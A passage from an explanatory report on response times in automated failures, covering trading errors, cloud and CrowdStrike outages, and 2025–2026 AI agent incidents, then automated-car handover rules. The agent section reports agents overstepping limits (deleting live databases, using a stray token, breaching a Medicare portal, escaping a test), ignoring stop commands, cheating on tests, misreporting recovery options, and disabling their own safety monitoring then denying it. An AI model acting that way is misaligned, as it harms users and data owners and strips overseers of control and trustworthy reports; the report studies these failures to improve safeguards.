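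Two minutes would be a good response time for people who have to notice an unusual position and work out whether it is a mistake. A check on each order blocks a faulty one before it can do any harm, so it doesn't depend on how fast people react. The SEC judged controls without such a check inadequate, so it did not need to specify a stopping time. The European rules, by contrast, set a time limit for alerts and require a kill function.

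Knight checked orders at several points before they reached the router, but the fault was in the router itself, so those checks could not catch it. The router's price control did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. The SEC concluded that Knight needed a control immediately before orders left for the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight made about 19,000 trades for each customer order, so this comparison would have exposed the fault almost at once.

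The rule had been in force for a year and did not prevent the accident. Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that they complied, but its staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011 a different trading desk had used leftover test data to generate real price quotes, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

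In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). Knight had lost roughly that much every 70 seconds during the fault. By then the firm had merged with another trading company, Getco. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* reports that the new chief executive told clients the firm had added automatic alerts and controls that shut down trading at set thresholds.

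Other firms still have trouble with the same requirements. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists recent failings, including missing limits, limits set at unreasonable levels, and order types that firms had left out of their checks. A firm can check every order before sending it and still be poorly protected if it sets the limit too high.

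### Citigroup's mistaken order, May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had many such checks when one of its traders made a mistake on 2 May 2022. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index. This created an order to sell shares worth $444 billion.

Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm a total of £61.6 million in 2024. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give the times that are missing for Knight.

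| Time (London) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:54 | Trader enters the order |
| 08:56 | Pop-up window lists 711 warnings; trader overrides those that allow it |
| 08:56:40 | Orders start to enter the trading algorithm |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | 284 alerts appear on a monitoring team's screen |
| 09:07 | Trader notices a wrong position |
| 09:10:30 | Trader cancels the order after several attempts |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team e-mails the first |

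The trader had checked the size of the order before sending it. But a price feed was down, so the software used −1 in place of the index price of about $7,684. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which seemed right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value.

The pop-up window displayed only 18 of its 711 warnings at a time, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling. One hidden warning concerned the total value of the order, but because the price feed was down, it stated only that the software could not find the value. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

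Citigroup's trader cancelled the order 13 minutes and 50 seconds after trading began. About 10 minutes of that, or 75%, passed before anyone at Citigroup recognised that the firm had made a mistake. The trader then needed about three and a half minutes to find the error and cancel the order. Knight's staff saw their problem quickly but could not locate it, while the person who noticed Citigroup's problem had entered the order and knew where to look.

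The trader caught the error partly by luck, after opening the risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded a different trade correctly. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and a desk that usually monitored orders from outside clients was covering for it. Instead of passing on the 284 alerts, that desk was calling other trading desks and checking news services to find out why the market was falling. The second monitoring team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and the team's e-mail came 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

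The automatic controls did much better than the monitoring teams.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits the trader could not override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade until cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

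Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation, about 0.3% of the mistaken order, and lost $48 million. The controls limited the harm, but so did the trader's choice of an algorithm that spreads its sales over the day to avoid trading too much at once. This slowed the harm and gave the trader more time to find the mistake, whereas Power Peg sent its orders as fast as it could.

A quick human response might have come too late to protect the market. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. If the monitoring desk had reacted to the alerts immediately and then taken the same three and a half minutes as the trader, it would have cancelled the order at about 09:00. Citigroup's loss would probably have been smaller, but much of the fall in prices could already have happened by then.

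Some controls were too loose. Citigroup limited each stock in an order to $2 billion, and cut that limit to $250 million after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and never reviewed the change. This control caught only eight of the orders.

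The most important control, an automatic block on orders above a set total value, was missing in London. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion, less than a hundredth of the mistaken order. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order before the first sale. Citigroup introduced it there on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the mistake.

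## Software faults that spread worldwide: Google Cloud in 2025 and CrowdStrike in 2024

A limit like the one at Citigroup's New York desk can work because every order passes through it. Software updates and settings instead go out from one place to thousands or millions of machines, and a faulty one can reach them all before anyone notices. This happened to the security company CrowdStrike on 19 July 2024 and to Google Cloud, which rents out computing and storage, on 12 June 2025. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, and Google switched off its faulty code after about 40 minutes. Full recovery then took hours for Google and days for CrowdStrike's customers.

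### The blank fields in Google's policy entry

Programs use Google Cloud by sending it requests. A service called Service Control checks each request, for example to confirm that the customer is authorised and within a usage quota. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a regional database. Google copies policy changes to all these databases almost instantly because quotas apply worldwide.

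On 29 May 2025 Google added code for a new quota check. It installed the code region by region, which should have confined any fault to one region. But the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the installation. That part therefore stayed inactive, as the old code in Knight Capital's faulty deployment had until a flag activated it.

The policy change two weeks later contained blank fields, and copies reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same entry and crashed again. Requests failed across Google Cloud and in products such as Gmail and Google Meet, although virtual machines already running kept working.

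### Forty minutes to switch off the check

Ventrata, whose online checkout depended on Google Cloud, reproduced Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The times below come from that report, except those at 61, 105 and 453 minutes, which come from the status updates collected in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025).

| Minutes after the policy change | Pacific time | Event |
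|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 10:45 | Policy change enters the databases |
| 2 | 10:47 | Engineers are assessing the incident |
| 10 | 10:55 | Engineers have found the cause and are preparing the off switch |
| 25 | 11:10 | Off switch is ready to roll out |
| 40 | 11:25 | Rollout is complete; smaller regions begin to recover |
| 61 | 11:46 | Google posts its first public notice |
| 105 | 12:30 | Google reports recovery everywhere except us-central1 |
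| 160 | 13:25 | Service Control has recovered in us-central1 |
| 453 | 18:18 | Last affected product recovers |

Detection took at most 2 of the first 40 minutes (5%) and diagnosis about 8 (20%). Google spent the other 30 (75%) on the off switch, 15 preparing it and 15 rolling it out, even though it had already built the switch into the new code as a precaution. In Tempe and at Knight, diagnosis took most of the time.

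A faster response by engineers could have shortened the worldwide outage but not prevented it, because the entry reached every region within seconds.

Google's published times differ slightly. In its preliminary report, Google (2025) lists the incident as lasting three hours, from 10:49 to 13:49, while the full report gives up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes for us-central1. The preliminary report also puts recovery in the other regions at 12:48, 18 minutes later than the status update does. The later times may include products that took longer to recover than Service Control itself.

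Some customers saw little improvement when the rollout finished. The software company GitLab received its first alerts at 11:06 Pacific time, about 10 minutes after Google found the cause, according to GitLab's *Incident Review*. Its services began to recover at about 12:55, an hour and a half after Google completed the rollout. Google's first public notice was late because the outage had also taken down the system for posting notices. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

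### Why us-central1 took longer

The off switch let Service Control run again, but each restarting copy had to read from the regional database. In us-central1, one of Google's larger regions, so many copies restarted at once that they overloaded the database. Google calls this a herd effect.

An invented example shows how such an overload can sustain itself. Suppose 6,000 servers restart at once, and each sends one request to a database that can answer 100 a second. Each server resends its request if no answer arrives within 10 seconds. After 10 seconds, the database has answered 1,000 servers, and the other 5,000 resend their requests. If the database works through requests in order, it spends the next 50 seconds answering the old requests, which the servers have already abandoned. By then the servers have abandoned their second requests too, and the queue keeps growing. If the servers had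 spread their first requests evenly over two minutes, the database would have received 50 a second and answered them all.

Randomised exponential backoff is the usual way to prevent servers from all retrying at once. After each failure a server waits longer before trying again, perhaps one second, then two, then four, with a random adjustment to each wait. Service Control lacked this protection, so engineers had to limit how quickly new copies of it started and send some of the traffic to other databases.

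By the full report's figures, us-central1 needed up to two more hours to recover after the rollout, or three quarters of the 160 minutes. The nuclear method counts actuation until the system reaches a safe state, which raises actuation's share of the time from 75% to 94%.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. The company sends it frequent updates describing new attack patterns. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these updates crashed Windows.

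In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor with a new template for attack patterns. The template had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first four updates based on the template used a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released an update with a specific pattern in the twenty-first field, which caused the sensor to try to read a twenty-first value, past the end of the list. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the update because it was also designed for a sensor that would supply 21 values.

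CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike treated the pattern updates as configuration data and sent them to all customers at once. Google had also released its code in stages but sent its policy data everywhere immediately.

### The 78 minutes before withdrawal

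CrowdStrike released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company says it identified the problem quickly but has not said how much of this time it spent on detection, diagnosis and withdrawal.

CrowdStrike's update crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to members of Congress in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a September 2024 hearing. That averages about 109,000 a minute, but the rate was probably much higher at the start, when the update reached computers that were already online. Withdrawing the update in half the time might therefore have prevented far fewer than half of the crashes.

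CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update at 05:27 UTC, which protected every computer that came online later. It was 6:27 a.m. in London and 1:27 a.m. in New York, so many office computers were presumably still off.

### Repairing computers that could not start

Withdrawing the faulty file was much less help to computers that had already crashed. The file was still on their disks, and the sensor loads early when Windows starts so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early. Many computers therefore crashed again each time they restarted.

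A computer could recover without manual repair if it restarted and downloaded the corrected file before crashing again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to plug computers into a wired network first, because they would connect sooner than over Wi-Fi. If this failed, someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Encrypted disks could also require a recovery key.

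CrowdStrike later offered a USB drive that removed the file, and then an automated repair. Adam Meyers, the CrowdStrike executive who testified at the hearing, recalled that the automated repair arrived "within the next day or so". His written statement and the company's web page date it to 22 July, three days after the crash.

| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 78 minutes | CrowdStrike withdraws the update |
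| 3 days | Automated repairs begin |
| 5.8 days | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online |
| 10.8 days | About 99% of Windows sensors are online |

CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the faulty update, about 0.5% of the time until 99% of sensors were online. Restoring a safe state was a separate job from stopping the cause, and mostly different people did it, since customers' own staff carried out many of the repairs. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled operations. One insurer, quoted at the hearing, estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

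The percentages make recovery look faster than it was for the computers that crashed, because CrowdStrike compared the number of all Windows sensors online with the number a week earlier, including those on computers that never crashed. If a quarter of the computers had crashed, for example, 97% online could mean that 12% of the crashed computers were still down. The 99% figure is harder to interpret because the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

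### How staged rollout gains time

After the crash, CrowdStrike began to release pattern updates in stages. It tests each update internally, then sends it to customers who have volunteered as early adopters, and then makes it generally available. Between stages, CrowdStrike allows "bake-in time", when it collects data from the computers that have the update and can withdraw the update if something is wrong. Customers can choose to wait longer or refuse an update.

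The effect of releasing an update in stages depends on how the wait between stages compares with the time needed to notice a fault and act. The next table uses invented stages and assumes that CrowdStrike takes 78 minutes to notice and act, as it did in 2024, that every computer crashes on receiving the update, and that a release to everyone would crash 8.5 million computers.

| Rollout | Computers crashed |
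|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 8.5 million |
| 1%, then everyone after 30 minutes | 8.5 million |
| 1%, 10% after an hour, everyone after two hours | 850,000 |
| 1%, then everyone after two hours | 85,000 |

In the last row, CrowdStrike still takes 78 minutes to withdraw the update, and the 85,000 computers are just as hard to repair. Staging only gives CrowdStrike more time before the update reaches everyone else. A 30-minute wait gains nothing, because the update would reach everyone else before CrowdStrike could withdraw it.

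CrowdStrike could probably hold back the next stage sooner than that, because it would only need to know that the first computers had crashed and could look for the cause afterwards. Google has promised to copy policy data gradually, with time to check it, which would help in the same way. If the blank entry had gone to one region first, engineers who noticed the crashes within two minutes could have kept it out of the others. They would still have needed about 40 minutes to roll out the off switch in the first region, and longer for full recovery if that region was as large as us-central1.

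A small first stage is less likely to reveal a rare fault. If an update crashes one computer in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 computers has only about a 10% chance of including a crash. Adding stages doesn't help if nothing in them triggers the fault, as happened with Google's new code. Google now plans to put important new code behind feature flags, settings that keep it off by default and let engineers turn it on gradually. It says this would have caught the fault before the outage.

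Customers who delay CrowdStrike's updates are better protected against faulty ones but more exposed to new attacks. CrowdStrike sends 10 to 12 pattern updates a day, and Meyers told the hearing that threats can change from minute to minute. The company cannot override a customer's decision to delay an update, even for an urgent threat.

### Changes that affect the stop or the recovery

Some other changes deal with the fault itself. CrowdStrike's sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it, so the same mistake should no longer crash a computer. Google plans to let Service Control keep serving requests when one of its checks fails. That seems a reasonable risk for quotas, where the worst result may be some excess use, but it would be dangerous for authorisation checks.

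Google also promised to use randomised backoff throughout its systems, which should shorten recovery. CrowdStrike has announced less to speed up repairs. When asked at the hearing how the company would avoid another difficult recovery, Meyers described the staged releases and customers' control over them. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that Symantec, another security company, crashed customers' computers with an update in 2007 and then built a way for them to return automatically to a working state. Staged releases do not protect the computers that receive a faulty update first, but automatic recovery would help them.

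Google had another outage on 27 February 2026, when a configuration change to a safety filter used by all its Gemini AI models caused errors for customers in the United States and on its global service. Google Cloud (2026) reports that an automated alert went off after 17 minutes and that service fully recovered after 118 minutes, once engineers had reversed the change and added capacity. Detection took 14% of that time. Google promised compulsory checks during rollouts.

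After a power failure in London on 20 October 2026, Google Cloud again restored service well after fixing the cause. Backup generators failed to start because their controller detected voltage on a disconnected supply line. The batteries ran out after 7 minutes, but staff needed 61 minutes from the failure to restore power from a standby supply. The server halls had power by 08:20, but most customers' services did not recover until 13:08, partly because engineers kept some offline while storage devices recovered from the sudden loss of power. Google Cloud has since rewritten the emergency procedure so that staff, who practise it twice a shift, can switch supplies or start the generators by hand before the batteries run out.

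## AI agents that acted before anyone could stop them, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks through software tools, for example by running commands on a computer or sending requests to another company's system. It usually works with its user's permissions, so that system treats its requests as the user's own. The faulty updates from Google and CrowdStrike caused crashes, which people notice quickly. But when an agent deletes the wrong database, every program involved may be working as designed, and the first sign of trouble can be the missing data.

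| Incident | Length of the harmful action | Who noticed | What ended it | Harm reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | Reports give only the day | The user, afterwards | It finished | Yes |
| OpenClaw agent deletes e-mails, February 2026 | Long enough for several stop messages | The user, as it happened | The user shut down its processes | Probably reversible |
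| Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's live database, April 2026 | 9 seconds | The founder, within 10 minutes | It finished | Yes, after about two days |
| OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal, June 2026 | About an hour or less | OpenAI, about 54 days later | It finished | No |

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings. The main account of what happened there on Friday 24 April 2026 is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test copy of the system when a login failed. The agent searched for another way in and found a token, a string of characters that authorises requests, in an unrelated file. It used the token to tell PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, to delete the storage volume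 that held the live database. Railway's system did not require confirmation.

The 9 seconds cover only the deletion request. Nobody could realistically have noticed, understood and acted in that time. Stopping the agent would probably not have helped either, because Railway's computers were already deleting the data. The time to intervene was earlier, while the agent was looking for a token, but Crane does not say how long that took. Someone reading the agent's commands as they appeared might have seen it open the unrelated file, but would also have had to realise that the token could delete live data. Crane himself did not know this, having created the token to add and remove web domains.

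Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within 10 minutes of the deletion. Crane therefore took at most 10 minutes to detect and diagnose it. That is much less than the 45 minutes Knight Capital needed to stop its orders, but up to 67 times as long as the deletion took.

Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, and it listed the rules it had broken. The list, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model composes such an explanation after the event and may produce one that is plausible rather than accurate. One of the rules it quoted forbids destructive commands that the user has not requested, but it refers to git, a tool for managing versions of code, so read strictly it did not cover a request to a hosting company.

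### Two days to restore data that still existed

Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS customers that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping these firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

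Full recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Good Morning America, 2026). That is about 1% of the two days. It isn't clear when Cooper found out about the deletion. Crane's post quotes Cooper's reply to the first alert and then complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, but Crane later said that Cooper had stepped in the moment he knew.

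Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion request also removed the list of the customer's backups, so they looked unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. It probably took most of the two days to reach someone who knew the data could be recovered.

Nine months earlier, wrong information about recovery had also caused trouble at Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, who runs the business software community SaaStr, had told the agent to make no changes. On the ninth day of his project, he discovered that it had deleted a live company database, Tom's Hardware reported. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the data. In a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025), Lemkin wrote that the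 rollback did work.

According to The Stack (2025), Replit's documentation stated that a rollback included database changes, but described this as affecting the development environment. Lemkin had lost a live database, so he had some reason to believe the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected it had made up its answer or didn't know the options. A user in his position would do better to try the rollback or ask the company than to rely on the agent that did the damage.

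### Stop messages that did not stop OpenClaw

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her e-mail and told it to confirm before acting. In February 2026 it began deleting messages without asking. Yue saw the mistake as it happened, but her first method of stopping the agent failed. Screenshots republished by the programmer Willison (2026) show the agent running commands to find and trash e-mails, and Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what is going on.

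Yue sent repeated stop commands from her phone. When they had no effect, she ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent. She later told the agent that she could not get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host", a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026).

Once Yue understood the problem, all the remaining time went to carrying out the stop, and how long that took depended on how far she was from the computer. A chat message gives an agent more text to process before its next step, so it stops the agent only if the model's next output complies. Ending the processes works regardless of the model's output. If Yue had been away from the building with no remote access to the Mac mini, the agent might have gone through the whole inbox.

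Other agents have continued after being told to stop. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to restrict agents to planning.

Yue said the agent had lost her original instruction during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, and anything the summary leaves out no longer affects the model. A full inbox is more likely to trigger this than a small one. Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks and come to trust it, as The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without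 permission* reports. Uber's operator in Tempe had likewise completed her route 73 times, and in both cases the earlier successes gave little warning of the failure.

According to the database, the agent tried to delete e-mails, while Yue told the agent that it had been deleting them. At least one of its commands was meant to move messages to the trash. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably have restored them.

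### Eighty-three days before OpenAI told Australia

In the Medicare breach, nobody tried to stop the agent because nobody knew what it was doing. OpenAI was training and evaluating the agent, an internal model, and had asked it to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This timeline comes mostly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises. Dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, except in the last row.

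| Date in 2026 | Days after the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | 0 | Agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 83 | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 84 | Staff see the e-mail |
| 15 September | 88 | Staff confirm the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | 92 | Prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it |
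| 23 September, in New York | About 97 | Prime minister reveals it publicly |

The time to stop the agent and the time to learn what it had done differ enormously here. The break-in was over within about an hour. OpenAI then took about 54 days to find it, 65% of the time before it told Services Australia, and 29 days to send the e-mail. (The often-quoted figure of 84 days starts from 18 June, the date of the breach in universal time.)

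Earlier notice would have let Services Australia fix the portal sooner, though it could not have undone the breach. Its staff could still confirm the vulnerability on 15 September, so other intruders could presumably have used it for at least 88 days. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records.

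OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It began the review after a more visible incident in July, when its models escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before it gave the Australian agencies a detailed account, and that it has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That reason explains the 29 days but not the 54. OpenAI attributed the breach itself to the internal model lacking the safeguards it puts on public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

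OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to work with the government on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

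### How companies found out

The attack on Hugging Face lasted a weekend. Hugging Face reported it to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. An OpenAI employee told Booth (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026) that the company closely monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system that is not monitored by default.

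OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Investigators later found that around 1,200 agents had used such a board to cheat on their test. The team had noticed something odd but had not worked out what it meant, much as Knight's staff could see a growing position but not its source.

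Anthropic learned of one incident by luck. Booth reports that an internal model gained access it was not supposed to have, and that the company found out after the model e-mailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). If an agent switches off the alert that would have exposed it, no one finds out until someone reviews the logs or an outsider complains. Detection can then take weeks instead of seconds or minutes, as it did with the Medicare breach. Operators cannot rely on asking the agent, since its answer may be false. A separate alarm that sounds whenever monitoring stops would help, provided that the agent cannot switch that off too.

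### Measurements of people and monitors

An automated monitor can intervene within seconds if it receives an action before the agent sends it. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes NightWatch, a program for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Such an agent may spend several seconds choosing a click while the screen changes. In one run, an agent playing a colour-matching game took 5.8 seconds to produce a click on a cyan square, and the squares moved in the meantime. NightWatch estimated a 97% probability that the target had changed and discarded the click. The agent's next click was correct. In another run, a server alarm went off about a second after the agent had started reasoning about an earlier alarm, and NightWatch interrupted the agent so that it could deal with the new one.

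These are selected examples, and the fault in each was an out-of-date screen, which is easier to recognise than a harmful command. Stopping the PocketOS deletion would have required a monitor that could tell a dangerous deletion from a routine one. But the 5.8 seconds are slightly longer than the whole period between first detection and impact in Tempe, and they are available only because the monitor works before the click is sent.

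People may fail to notice a problem however long they have. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents on tasks that included defects with no visible error. Participants ran tests and inspected output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed these defects, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a defect remains, and if the reviewer never finds it, the time needed has no upper limit.

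### Approval before the action

An approval step changes the comparison between time available and time needed, because the action waits until a person decides. Designers have built this step as pop-up suggestions, split screens on which a person confirms or rejects the agent's actions, and tools for planning a task with the agent (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025).

Yue's approval step was a sentence in the conversation, so it disappeared when the software shortened the conversation. Lemkin's freeze and Cursor's rule against destructive commands were also only text. Crane argues that the system receiving the request must require approval through a step the agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

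Approval also takes up people's attention. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 10 seconds to judge each one, approving them all would take 33 minutes an hour. The person would probably start clicking through, as Citigroup's trader did with a window of 711 warnings. If only two of the actions are deletions and the software asks about just those, the person spends 20 seconds an hour. Replit took a related approach with a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking the live system. Railway's own agent holds destructive operations until the user has reviewed them.

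### Narrower permissions and delayed deletion

Limits on an agent's permissions work even if nobody notices a problem. After Lemkin's loss, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said would prevent that kind of deletion. The separation protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction while the user is asleep.

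Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had the widest access because the process for creating it did not make the choice obvious. Narrower tokens did exist, but their limits apply more to where they work than to what they can do. A token created to manage the live project's domains could presumably still have deleted that project's data. Crane asked for tokens limited to specific operations, which would prevent this.

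Railway's most important change was to delay deletion. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but requests sent directly to its systems, like the agent's, took effect at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both, and also delays the deletion of backups. Crane took 10 minutes to raise the alarm, so with this delay he could have cancelled the deletion himself.

The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion before it ends. An owner who checks a volume once a week and gets no other warning has a 2 in 7 chance (29%) of doing so. Railway therefore also e-mails a link for restoring the volume. If the owner's staff took 35.5 hours to open that e-mail, as Services Australia did with OpenAI's, they would have 12.5 hours left to use the link.

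Delayed deletion can also confuse the person who asked for it. Railway user meirelon deleted a volume, saw it still listed, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). The success message did not include the 48-hour delay. An agent could make the same mistake and try a more drastic method, so the delay is safest if the agent's token cannot shorten it.

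None of this would have helped with the Medicare portal, where the agent read files it should not have been able to reach. Even a company that can restore a deleted database cannot make someone else's files private again after its agent has copied them.

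## The ten-second handover rule for automated cars

When an automated car needs its driver to take over, the main international rule requires it to alert the driver, wait at least 10 seconds, and then bring itself to a stop if the driver has not responded. Boeing, by contrast, assumed that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds, and the 737 MAX had no backup for a crew that took longer.

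The rule is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. They are Level 3 systems, which let drivers take their eyes off the road but require them to resume driving on request. At Level 2 drivers must keep watching the road, and at Level 4 the car needs no driver under the conditions it is designed for. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

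### From the request to a standstill

The regulation calls the request a transition demand.

| Seconds after the demand starts | What the car has to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Give a visual signal with a sound or vibration; suspend films and other distractions on its own screens |
| By 4 | Add a vibrating warning and make the demand more insistent |
| 10 or later | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
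| End of the manoeuvre | Stand still with its hazard lights on |

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. In the minimum risk manoeuvre it slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², less than half the maximum braking rate of the Uber car in Tempe. It should stop where the risk is lowest, for example on the hard shoulder, or in its own lane if it cannot get there. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

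The car may normally begin the stopping manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after it requests a handover, and the regulation sets no general latest time. The driver therefore normally has at least ten seconds to respond, but other road users have no guarantee that the car will have started to stop by then. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must request the handover early enough to stop short of the exit if the driver never responds.

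The next table shows how much road this takes if the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

The original 2021 regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. A car that drives itself above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The 10-second rule applies at every speed, so at 130 km/h the car has to ask the driver to take over more than half a kilometre before its exit.

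### Hazards less than ten seconds away

If a lorry drops its load 150 metres ahead, a car at 130 km/h reaches it in about 4 seconds. The regulation requires the car to handle this without the driver. It must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed it is allowed to drive, and it must perform an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

A collision counts as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it. By the formula used for the Tempe crash, *v*/2*a*, a car approaching a stationary obstacle reaches that point 3.6 seconds before impact at 130 km/h and 1.7 seconds before impact at 60 km/h. It then has to brake as hard as necessary, up to full braking, and may also swerve. At 130 km/h, a car that can brake at 9 m/s² can still stop in time if it starts braking 2.0 seconds before impact, which is 1.6 seconds after the collision becomes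 imminent. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, the car has to brake hard even if that will only soften the impact.

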